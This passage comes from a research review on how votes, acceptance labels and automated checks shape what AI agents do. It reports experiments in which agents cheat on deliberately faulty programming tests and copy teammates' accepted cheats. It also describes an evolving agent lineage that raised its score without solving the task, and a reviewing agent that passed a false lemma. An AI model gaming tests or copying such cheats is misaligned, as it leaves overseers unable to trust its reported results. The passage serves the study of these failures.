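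Feng and colleagues also report that agents' posts became less similar to their self-descriptions after a success, with average similarity falling from 0.34 to 0.24 among 3,528 agents. In the same paper, however, similarity also fell over an agent's first five days regardless of votes, and an agent's first post is often an introduction. A fair test of whether success causes the drift would compare the change after a highly upvoted post with the change after an ordinary post by a similar agent.

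Changes to the site's instructions offer somewhat better evidence, because the dates are known. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents in a new checklist not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. The checklist also included an instruction to upvote anything they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and the one for upvotes covers only four days after the change. They suggest that the operator's instructions changed agents' behavior far more than votes did in any measurement so far.

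### Do agents with little karma disappear?

Nearly all agents stop posting and commenting. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when the 40-day crawl ended. Two days is a short cutoff, but the number of active agents later fell, which shows that most did not come back.

That figure does not separate agents by karma. Even if agents with little karma left sooner, low karma might not be the cause, since an agent that leaves after an hour has little time to earn any. Owners may also switch off an agent because they have lost interest or because it costs money to run. Researchers could compare agents of the same age and activity that received different numbers of votes on their first posts, and check which were still active a month later. This would still not show selection in the full sense, because it would not show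 whether owners copied the successful agents.

Chirper.ai, an older network of agents, removes part of this confusion. People write a short description of an agent and the platform runs it, so owners do not have to keep their own programs running. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) collected more than 140 million posts by about 70,000 of these agents between May 2023 and April 2024. According to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), a 2025 comparison with Mastodon, a network of human users, covered the form of posts, the centrality of users, personal disclosures and abuse. Those topics do not include whether likes changed what agents wrote.

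### Agents that see what others chose

Unlike observation of a live site, an experiment can vary the vote counts that agents see. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose among unknown songs, by replacing the songs with 48 sets of newly generated titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

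The researchers created 17 separate worlds for each of 13 models, using 168,480 agents in all. In one world, 1,440 agents chose without any information about others. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations every song had received, with the titles in random order. In the last eight, agents saw the same counts, but with the most recommended songs listed first.

Visible counts changed the results for every model. Songs that did well in one world often did poorly in another, even with the same model and the same songs. For all 13 models, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did.

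The agents' average departure from independent choices was about nine times as large as in Music Lab when the order was random, and four times as large with ranked lists. People in Music Lab tended to correct early mistakes, with later choices matching independent tastes better than earlier ones in 15 of 16 worlds. Among agents with ranked lists, the average correction was close to zero.

These comparisons with people are rough, because the people listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics. The comparison between agents with and without counts is much more reliable. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with ranked lists. Newer models may follow the crowd even less on a simple task like this. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of 4 also reduced herding but did not eliminate it.

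Hashemi and colleagues gave agents no reward for accuracy, and there is no correct answer when judging a song. Their benchmark is what agents approve of independently of one another, which could be a poor proxy for quality. On a site that ranks posts by votes, herding adds further error because a post's score also depends on who happens to vote first.

Other studies suggest the same but cannot isolate the effect of the count. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, simulated the Chinese network Weibo with 558 agents and found that posts with more likes and reposts attracted more engagement. The researchers did not control the counts, so appealing posts may simply have attracted both high counts and further engagement. They did control what the prompt said about normal behavior. When it described liking as the usual response, agents liked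 15–25% of the posts they saw, compared with 4–10% without that information. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied a population of agents that formed spontaneously on a public wiki. They reproduced most of its structure by assuming that each agent copied whatever it was shown.

### Changing the feed

If agents follow what a feed shows them, a different ranking rule might reward different posts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* with 500 simulated users. The users' profiles came from an American election survey, and GPT-4o-mini made their decisions. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. In the basic version, strangers' posts were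 more likely to appear if others had reposted them often.

Attention became very unequal. A tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. About 92% of follower links connected users in the same political group. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers (correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then made six changes, one at a time. The table gives averages over five runs.

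| Version | Most followers of any user | Most reposts of any post |
|---|---|---|
| Basic feed | 203 | 243 |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | 57 |
| Often reposted posts shown less | 132 | 121 |
| More posts from political opponents | 188 | 181 |
| Preference for empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 |
| Repost and follower counts hidden | 190 | 169 |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | 200 |

Ordering posts by time had the largest effect on inequality, lowering the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51. But it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence, perhaps because extreme posts stand out more in an unfiltered feed. Favoring empathy and reasoning, a form of bridging, was the only change that substantially weakened this link. It also lowered the share of follows between members of the same political group to about 87%, but concentrated attention slightly more overall.

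Hiding the counts did little to reduce inequality because the feed still favoured posts with many reposts, so this result does not contradict the song experiment. An operator who wants to prevent herding would probably have to change the ranking as well as the display.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems arise even without recommendation algorithms. Their basic feed does not support this, because half of it already promotes posts with high engagement. Their chronological feed is a better test. Removing the promotion greatly reduced inequality but did not reduce political sorting.

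Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the simulation may be a poor guide to how people would respond. This matters less for networks of AI agents, where the behaviour of language models is the subject of study, although the agents in this simulation were playing voters with assigned political views.

Later work has begun to check the method against experiments on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), co-written by researchers at Meta, gave 13,835 agents feeds of real posts from X and tried three ways of drawing attention to verified news. Moving news to prominent positions increased engagement with it more than adding news or attaching a celebrity's name. Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in a similar experiment on people. The paper made no such comparison for moving news up the feed, the change with the largest effect.

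## How does accepted work shape what other agents do?

Agents that write software or do research together read one another's finished work, often with a mark showing whether it passed. The mark applies to a single piece of work, whereas karma on Moltbook sums up an agent's whole history. The mark becomes a selection signal when agents use it to decide what to imitate. This kind of selection spreads ways of doing a task, so nobody has to copy or delete an agent for it to happen.

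*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on what happens when work is marked incorrectly, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The agents worked on programming problems they could pass only by cheating.

### A test that correct work fails

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made its problems by changing one expected answer in an existing set of tests. If a correct program returns 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. Correct code then fails that test, so any code that passes it must violate the instructions.

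Vaid's instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could therefore either submit correct code and fail, or stop and explain why the task was impossible. In earlier work on the same kind of problem, Zhong and colleagues had found that instructions make a large difference to how often models cheat. The strictest wording, which told models to stop if a test contradicted the task, cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of problems. On larger software tasks, strict wording cut cheating only from 66% to 54%, but the option to hand the task to a human brought it down to 9%.

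In Vaid's team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, each entry was labelled "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. No honest solution could pass those tests, so only code that cheated could be labelled "accepted".

The paper's total of 20,111 agents includes repeat counts, because agents in the two experiments with several rounds are counted once per round. Counting each agent only once gives about 12,400. Four-fifths of the 20,111 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results below are for that model unless another is named.

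### After one accepted cheat

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% (4 of 60) cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid attributed the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

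In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams wrote these records themselves, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat as well. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson raises a similar doubt about events outside the laboratory, where agents that come across a peer's cheating may already have been looking for a way to cheat.

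Records that the researcher planted avoid this problem, because chance decides which agents see a cheat. The table shows how many agents cheated when the planted record contained zero, one or three accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat therefore added 41 to 77 percentage points. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

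The habit of cheating also carried over to new work, but mainly within one conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

### Permission or method?

Vaid considers two explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, showing agents that the group tolerates the cheat despite the rule. Or the record may show agents how to pass, since every correct solution failed and a teammate's code passed.

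The next table shows the factors separately. "Rule stated" means that agents had read the sentence about how work gets accepted. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What agents could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammate's work, rule not stated | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| No teammate's work, rule stated | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Unlabelled cheat, rule not stated | 54 of 84 (64%) |
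| Accepted cheat, rule not stated | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Unlabelled cheat, rule stated | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Accepted cheat, rule stated | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Showing agents the code alone, with neither a label nor the rule, raised cheating from 6% to 64%, which is strong evidence for the method explanation. But the rule alone raised it to 44%, so many agents could invent a cheat once they knew that passing the tests was enough. Marking the code as accepted led most of the remaining agents to cheat as well.

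Changing only the label gives more direct evidence that agents treat acceptance as permission. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. The same line also reported a penalty for the cheater, so fear of being penalized may explain part of the fall. Most agents also cheated after seeing a cheat labeled "rejected". They could still see the method, and could run the visible tests and find that it worked.

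An AI reviewer that read the code did better, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated themselves. Nearly all the agents in this experiment saw a cheat, so the experiment cannot show how many would have cheated without seeing one. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would reduce cheating.

A third possibility is that an agent takes acceptance as evidence that the odd test answer is what the user wants. In one experiment, when a note beside the accepted cheat said that the test was faulty, GPT-4.1's cheating rate fell from 86% to 44% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 61% to 32%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%. Some of the cheating by GPT-4.1 and Terra may therefore have come from misplaced trust in the test, although the note may also have reminded them of the rule.

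The agents' own explanations suggest that they took acceptance as permission to cheat. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid acknowledges that written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a choice, so the label experiments are stronger evidence. Vaid also looked in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for the internal pattern that appears when it is told that cheating is allowed. On a scale where working alone is 0 and explicit permission is 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little evidence that the labels matter.

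*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) used a task in which breaking the rule required no special method. Twelve models recommended suppliers under a regulation that required certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much, and any model could break the rule by naming a cheaper supplier. When enforcement was weak, news that a peer had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit clearly reduced compliance in only two of the twelve models. What happens to others can thus change an agent's behaviour without teaching it a new method. But an agent can also learn from a peer's fine that penalties are real, so these results do not isolate the effect of permission either.

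Both of Vaid's explanations seem partly right, and each calls for a different fix by the operator. Correcting a label withdraws the approval but leaves the working code where the next agent can read it.

### Warnings from honest teammates

Vaid also tested whether honest agents could stop the spread. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat made no real difference, with 53 of 84 cheating.

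Warnings were less effective when the cheat had been accepted. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about an accepted one. The placement of the message also mattered. When an honest agent left a note in the record above its own code, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

When the record had no labels, more warnings reduced cheating. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Vaid recommends that warnings reach the team before the system accepts the work, and that honest agents be able to get an acceptance reversed.

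### One cheater among 256

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether cheating would spread beyond one team. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round. None of the code had labels, so any spread came from example rather than acceptance.

On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated after three rounds. Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly shuffled links and 26% in networks where neighbours were also linked to each other, but there were too few networks to tell whether the difference was real.

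On the second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though each network again had a planted cheater. Vaid does not explain why. The cheat may have been harder to reproduce or more obviously wrong. In these networks, cheating spread only with one model on one problem, and two problems are too few to show which outcome is more typical.

Some of the cheating on the first problem also began without a cheating neighbour, perhaps because the agents had seen honest work fail. In a smaller experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record. The failed work showed them that honest code would not pass, although it contained no cheating and had not been approved.

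Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The experiments show how a cheat can spread once it is present, but not how often one arises in working groups of agents or whether other accepted violations spread the same way. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI agents devoted much effort to the grader instead of their tasks. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) puts the group at roughly 1,200 agents, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained no score from that effort.

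### When honest work can pass too

Correct code passes most tests in ordinary projects, so accepted work includes honest examples as well as cheats, and other agents may imitate either. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models on coding tasks with an exploitable grader until the models cheated, then showed the models' passing code to 14 other models as examples.

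The results depended heavily on the model and on the form of the cheat. With ten examples from the more influential source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. This is the reverse of Vaid's finding, where the Claude model was the honest one, so one experiment's ranking of models is a poor guide to the next. The newer Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17% of submissions under the same conditions, and GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of the tasks where its first attempt had failed and it could try again.

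Hu and colleagues derived a condition for a rare cheat to grow. Suppose each agent sees *k* accepted examples chosen at random, and a small share *x* of all accepted work consists of cheats. The chance that an agent's sample contains one cheat is then about *k* × *x*. Let θ be the chance that such an agent cheats successfully, and let *u* be the chance that an agent with only honest examples passes honestly. The next round of accepted work contains about *k* × *x* × θ cheats for every *u* honest solutions, so

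new share of cheats ≈ R × *x*, where R = *k* × θ / *u*

The share of cheats grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With five examples and θ = 0.1, an agent that solves 80% of problems honestly has R = 0.625, and a 4% share of cheats falls to 2.5%. If the agent solves only 25% honestly, R is 2 and the share doubles to 8%. The cheat is equally tempting in both cases, but at 80% more honest work passes and dilutes the cheats.

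The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example, and it holds only while cheats are rare. It agrees with the broad pattern Hu and colleagues observed when agents passed code along a chain. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On tasks that an agent solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and in one model it grew. In that model's chains, the comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive. Vaid's problems are the extreme case because *u* is zero, so no honest work can dilute the cheats.

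A record of passing tests can also affect which agents get work. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign each new task to one of four coders, based on their earlier submissions and pass records. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. The coordinators did not cheat, but giving the cheater more work could also expose other agents to more of its code. Most reviewers also let through more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the original tests.

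When an agent wrote the team's final answer from four candidates, it almost never delivered a cheat if an honest candidate had also passed. It delivered cheats more often when only the cheating candidate had passed.

### How unfiltered text loses its rare words

Published text goes through a similar loop, in which agents write, people and programs decide what to publish, and later models learn from what was published. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses this loop with n-gram models, which generate each word using counts of what followed the previous few words in earlier text. These models are far simpler than current language models, but they allow exact results.

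Take the case without any filter. A model learns the word frequencies of a text, writes a replacement of *M* words, and the next model learns from the replacement. A word with frequency *p* fails to appear in the replacement with probability

(1 − *p*)^*M*

A word that occurs once in a 100,000-word text has about a 37% chance of being missing from a replacement of the same length. The loss is permanent, because these models cannot produce a word that is missing from their training text. Common words are very unlikely to be lost this way.

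Riis calls this drift, by analogy with the chance loss of rare gene variants in small populations. The process doesn't disfavour rare words, because a word's expected frequency in the next text equals its present frequency. Some rare words become common by luck, but most eventually disappear. A word that fills *k* of *M* places eventually vanishes with probability 1 − *k*/*M*. Keeping part of the old text in each round slows the process without changing that probability.

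Phrases are more fragile than words because all their parts have to survive in the right order. Riis ran the loop on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, replacing the whole text twelve times with the output of a model that used the two preceding words as context. Afterward, 47% of the original vocabulary remained, but only 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. Drift can also be useful. In a trial with Jane Austen's novels, it removed spelling variants that Riis had planted, although it removed rare words too.

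### What a filter leaves behind

Riis describes selection with a short formula. Let *p*(*a*) be the chance that a model continues a text with *a*, and *w*(*a*) the chance that the result will gain acceptance. Among accepted texts, the share that continue with *a* is

*q*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) × *w*(*a*) / *V*

where *V* is the overall acceptance rate, found by adding up *p* × *w* over all the possible continuations. This is Bayes' rule: *q* is the probability of *a* given that the text was accepted.

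Suppose 60% of the agents on a forum currently blame a program's crashes on the memory, 30% on the network and 10% on the clock. One site publishes an explanation only if the suggested repair works in a test, which happens for 10% of the memory explanations, 20% of the network explanations and 80% of the clock explanations. The acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the clock's share of published explanations is 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%.

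Another site publishes whatever looks typical, so an answer's chance of acceptance equals its current share. The clock's share there falls to 0.01 / 0.46, or about 2%. The table shows both sites over two rounds, assuming that agents learn the published shares exactly and the test's pass rates stay the same.

| Explanation | At the start | Test, round 1 | Test, round 2 | Typical, round 1 | Typical, round 2 |
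|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 60% | 30% | 7% | 78% | 94% |
| Network | 30% | 30% | 15% | 20% | 6% |
| Clock | 10% | 40% | 78% | 2% | 0.1% |

Both sites lose variety, so losing variety does not by itself show that a filter is bad. The test site converges on the explanation that works, while the other site converges on the one that was common at the start. Drift adds to the difference, because an answer with a share of 0.1% can easily vanish by chance.

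Riis compares "normative" publication, where text has to meet some standard, with "descriptive" publication, where agents publish what the current text leads them to write, without applying a standard. Descriptive publication can do damage even when it doesn't favour common answers, by erasing patterns longer than the agents' memory.

Checking work before it is published can preserve a pattern that agents cannot reliably produce on their own. Suppose the agents learn from a text that repeats 0011, in which only four blocks of three symbols occur: 001, 011, 110 and 100. An agent that remembers just one symbol finds that 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow either symbol. It therefore writes the equivalent of coin flips, in which all eight possible blocks are equally common. If agents publish this output unchecked, the pattern is lost, and even a later reader with a longer memory cannot learn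 it from the published text. A checker that accepts only blocks from the original pattern would reject half the output and keep all four blocks at their original frequencies.

Riis measures such patterns by the amount of information in the text that a short-memory model cannot reproduce, in bits per block. In this example, the amount is 1 bit. In a larger calculation with five symbols and 40 rounds, it fell almost to zero under descriptive publication but settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, under a normative rule. In both versions, agents publishing by the rule supplied 80% of the new text and short-memory agents supplied the rest.

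The standard in that calculation was a randomly generated set of preferred blocks, unrelated to truth, so the result shows that a fixed standard can preserve structure whether or not it is a good one. Vaid's faulty test was also a standard. In Riis's formula, cheats have *w* = 1 on those problems and honest solutions have *w* = 0. If 7% of submissions are cheats, as they were among agents working alone, then *q* = 0.07 × 1 / (0.07 × 1 + 0.93 × 0) = 1, so every accepted submission is a cheat even though 93% of submissions are honest.

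Riis proves that a model trained to predict the next word in accepted text will approach *q* as closely as its design allows, without doing any filtering itself. Its training data includes the finished work but not the failed attempts, so it can learn what a good result looks like more easily than how to search for one, for instance when debugging a program. The work that Vaid's teams rejected included the honest reports of the faulty test, so a model trained only on what the teams accepted would have no examples of an agent reporting the fault.

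## Can agents be selected by outcomes that someone checks?

When agents imitate accepted work, the standard for acceptance determines what spreads, so an operator needs a standard that depends on the facts. A selection signal is external if it does not depend on a judge's impression and the agent cannot change it by persuasion.

Checked outcomes come closest to this, and the table compares four kinds.

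| Check | Cost | Delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Low for a short proof, but writing a long one formally is expensive | Seconds to hours | Statements that someone can express in a formal language |
| Running the code | Computing time, plus the work of writing tests | Seconds to hours | Behaviour that the tests exercise |
| Sales after returns | Real customers and refunds | Weeks | Defects that buyers notice in time |
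| Resolved forecasts | Low, once someone has written a clear question | Days to years | Events with a clear public result |

Some outcomes are more external than others, meaning that the agent has less influence over them. If one agent sells 100 watch cases and gets 30 back, while another sells 80 and gets 4 back, the first leads on sales but the second leads after returns, by 76 to 70. Buyers deciding whether to return a case still rely on their impressions, but they have the product in hand. An agent can also improve its sales after returns by talking customers out of returning things.

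A forecast's outcome is an external check on the forecaster only if the forecaster cannot influence the event. An agent that predicts a fall in a share price, and can also sell the share or write about it, may be able to make its prediction come true. Tests of code are less useful when the agent can write code to fit them. In its *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation group METR therefore judged an agent's code with tests the agent had not seen, taken from a human programmer's solution.

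### Breeding programs against a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies selection to programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes what the user supplies: a statement of the problem, a simple first program, and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The system then repeats a loop, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out:

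1. It draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles and runs the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. Only correct programs with top scores go back into the database.

If AlphaEvolve always bred from the single best program, the population would soon lose its variation. To avoid this, it can keep several separate subpopulations, called islands, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

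The method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the algebra. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists other uses, including data-centre scheduling, simpler circuits for AI chips and more efficient training of language models.

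Several open-source systems have followed, among them OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Another, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. The second comparison is fairer because all three systems had the same budget.

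In AlphaEvolve, a fixed rule picks the parents and the language model only proposes changes. Some newer systems let the agent control more of the search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes one called Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent reads every earlier version with its score and decides what to change next. The agent's judgement replaces the rule for picking parents, but the scores still come from outside the agent.

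A score can miss its target even when it comes from running the code. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the archive of self-modifying coding agents, one lineage raised its score without solving the problem that the score was meant to measure. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be. This corrects for agents that score well but leave poor descendants, but not for a flawed test, because the descendants' scores also come from tests.

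### Agent teams and a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof and rejects any proof with a gap.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days using about six billion tokens. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the rest on Prove2Me, a platform that links each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on. Once Lean accepted a proof, other agents could build on the theorem. Selection acted only on pieces of work, as in Vaid's teams, because nobody copied or deleted agents according to their results.

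The agents also reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma because it had argued one case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample. Such a review is a form of approval, and here it served as a first filter that took little effort. A mistaken review could waste days of work, but it could not let a false lemma into the proof as long as the kernel worked correctly.

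Reliable proof checking was not enough for success. In several earlier attempts, Lean rejected wrong proofs just as reliably, but the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, where agents could see which statements were still open.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. They gave 1,000 agents a shared database and a list of 60 statements, and a grader checked what the agents submitted to the main copy of the code. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third of the tokens, and produced a proof a seventh as long. But it started with 47 lemmas from the first proof, and 59 of the 60 statements were milestones on a known route, so part of the saving came from the earlier work.

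A proof checker can also reject work that experts have approved. In October 2026 the company Axiom published a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the errors found in the published articles were small, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and used a different argument.

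### What a passing proof leaves to people

Lean's kernel checks that a proof proves a particular formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example in which the intended claim is that every prime above 2 is odd, but the formal version adds the condition that the prime equals 4. Since 4 is not prime, no number meets the conditions, and the theorem is vacuously true. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning without warning, as when 2 − 3 equals 0 in its natural numbers.

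Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such defects in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, with about 10,000 problems. A program could certify the defect in 398 of these cases, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict one another. These counts don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms. Defects can raise a prover's score, because an empty theorem is easy to prove, or lower it, because a false theorem can't be proved.

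Selection is riskiest when agents write both the statements and the proofs. An operator who copies the agents with the most finished proofs then rewards those that choose weak statements. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) therefore does not treat the number of unproved gaps as a measure of quality. Under its rules, a faithful statement with a gap in its proof counts as progress, but a proved statement that misses the intended meaning must be removed. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) warns that such errors spread in a shared library, because later authors may cite a trivial fact as if it were a deep theorem.

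Anthropic avoided this problem for its final theorem by fixing the goal before the agents started. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem they proved matched the goal, so a weak definition in an intermediate step could not weaken the result. However, several of the intermediate theorems have famous names but cover only the special cases the proof needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results.

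Even when the right person writes a problem statement, it may not be what they intended. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved problem 124 in a public list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, which Nguyễn (2025) opened, Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, confirmed that the proof was correct. But Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the easier version, and a proof checker cannot determine whether he did.

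A correct Lean proof also does not show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. In one example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT an incorrect written proof of a true theorem and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof that used a different argument. A user who saw only that the code had passed could conclude that the written proof was right.

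Software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, that let Lean report success for a proof the kernel had not properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a later bug outside the kernel that made a false proof look checked. Anthropic guarded against such faults by rebuilding its whole proof and running it through a second, independently written kernel.

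The run that produced the Fermat proof also had no signal for duplication or ease of maintenance, which Lean does not reward. About two in five theorem statements in the proof's files repeat one from another file word for word, and agents redeclared one basic lemma in more than 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. These are serious faults in a library that people want to read and maintain. The shorter proof by Martin and colleagues suggests that much of the length was unnecessary.

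### A score that rewards honest forecasts

Proofs cover only mathematics and whatever people can express formally. Forecasts reach further into ordinary life, but one result says little about whether a forecast was good. An agent that gives rain a 70% chance is not wrong when the day stays dry. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(*q* − *y*)²

where *q* is the probability the agent reports, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a squared error, so lower is better. An agent that always reports 50% scores 0.25.

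If the agent believes that the true probability is *p*, its expected score is

*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The agent cannot change *p* × (1 − *p*), which comes from the event's uncertainty. The other part is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Therefore, an agent that earns the negative of its Brier score maximises its expected reward by reporting exactly what it believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

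A more obvious rule would give the agent a reward equal to the probability it assigned to the actual result. At *p* = 0.7 it would receive 0.7 × *q* + 0.3 × (1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4 × *q* on average, which is highest when it reports 100%. Training that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a similar fault, because it rewards accuracy regardless of how sure the model should be. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained this way will become overconfident.

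### How picking the winner undoes it

A proper scoring rule encourages agents to report honestly if they are trying to maximize their average score. If an operator copies only the top scorer, agents are selected for finishing first instead, and the rule may no longer keep them honest.

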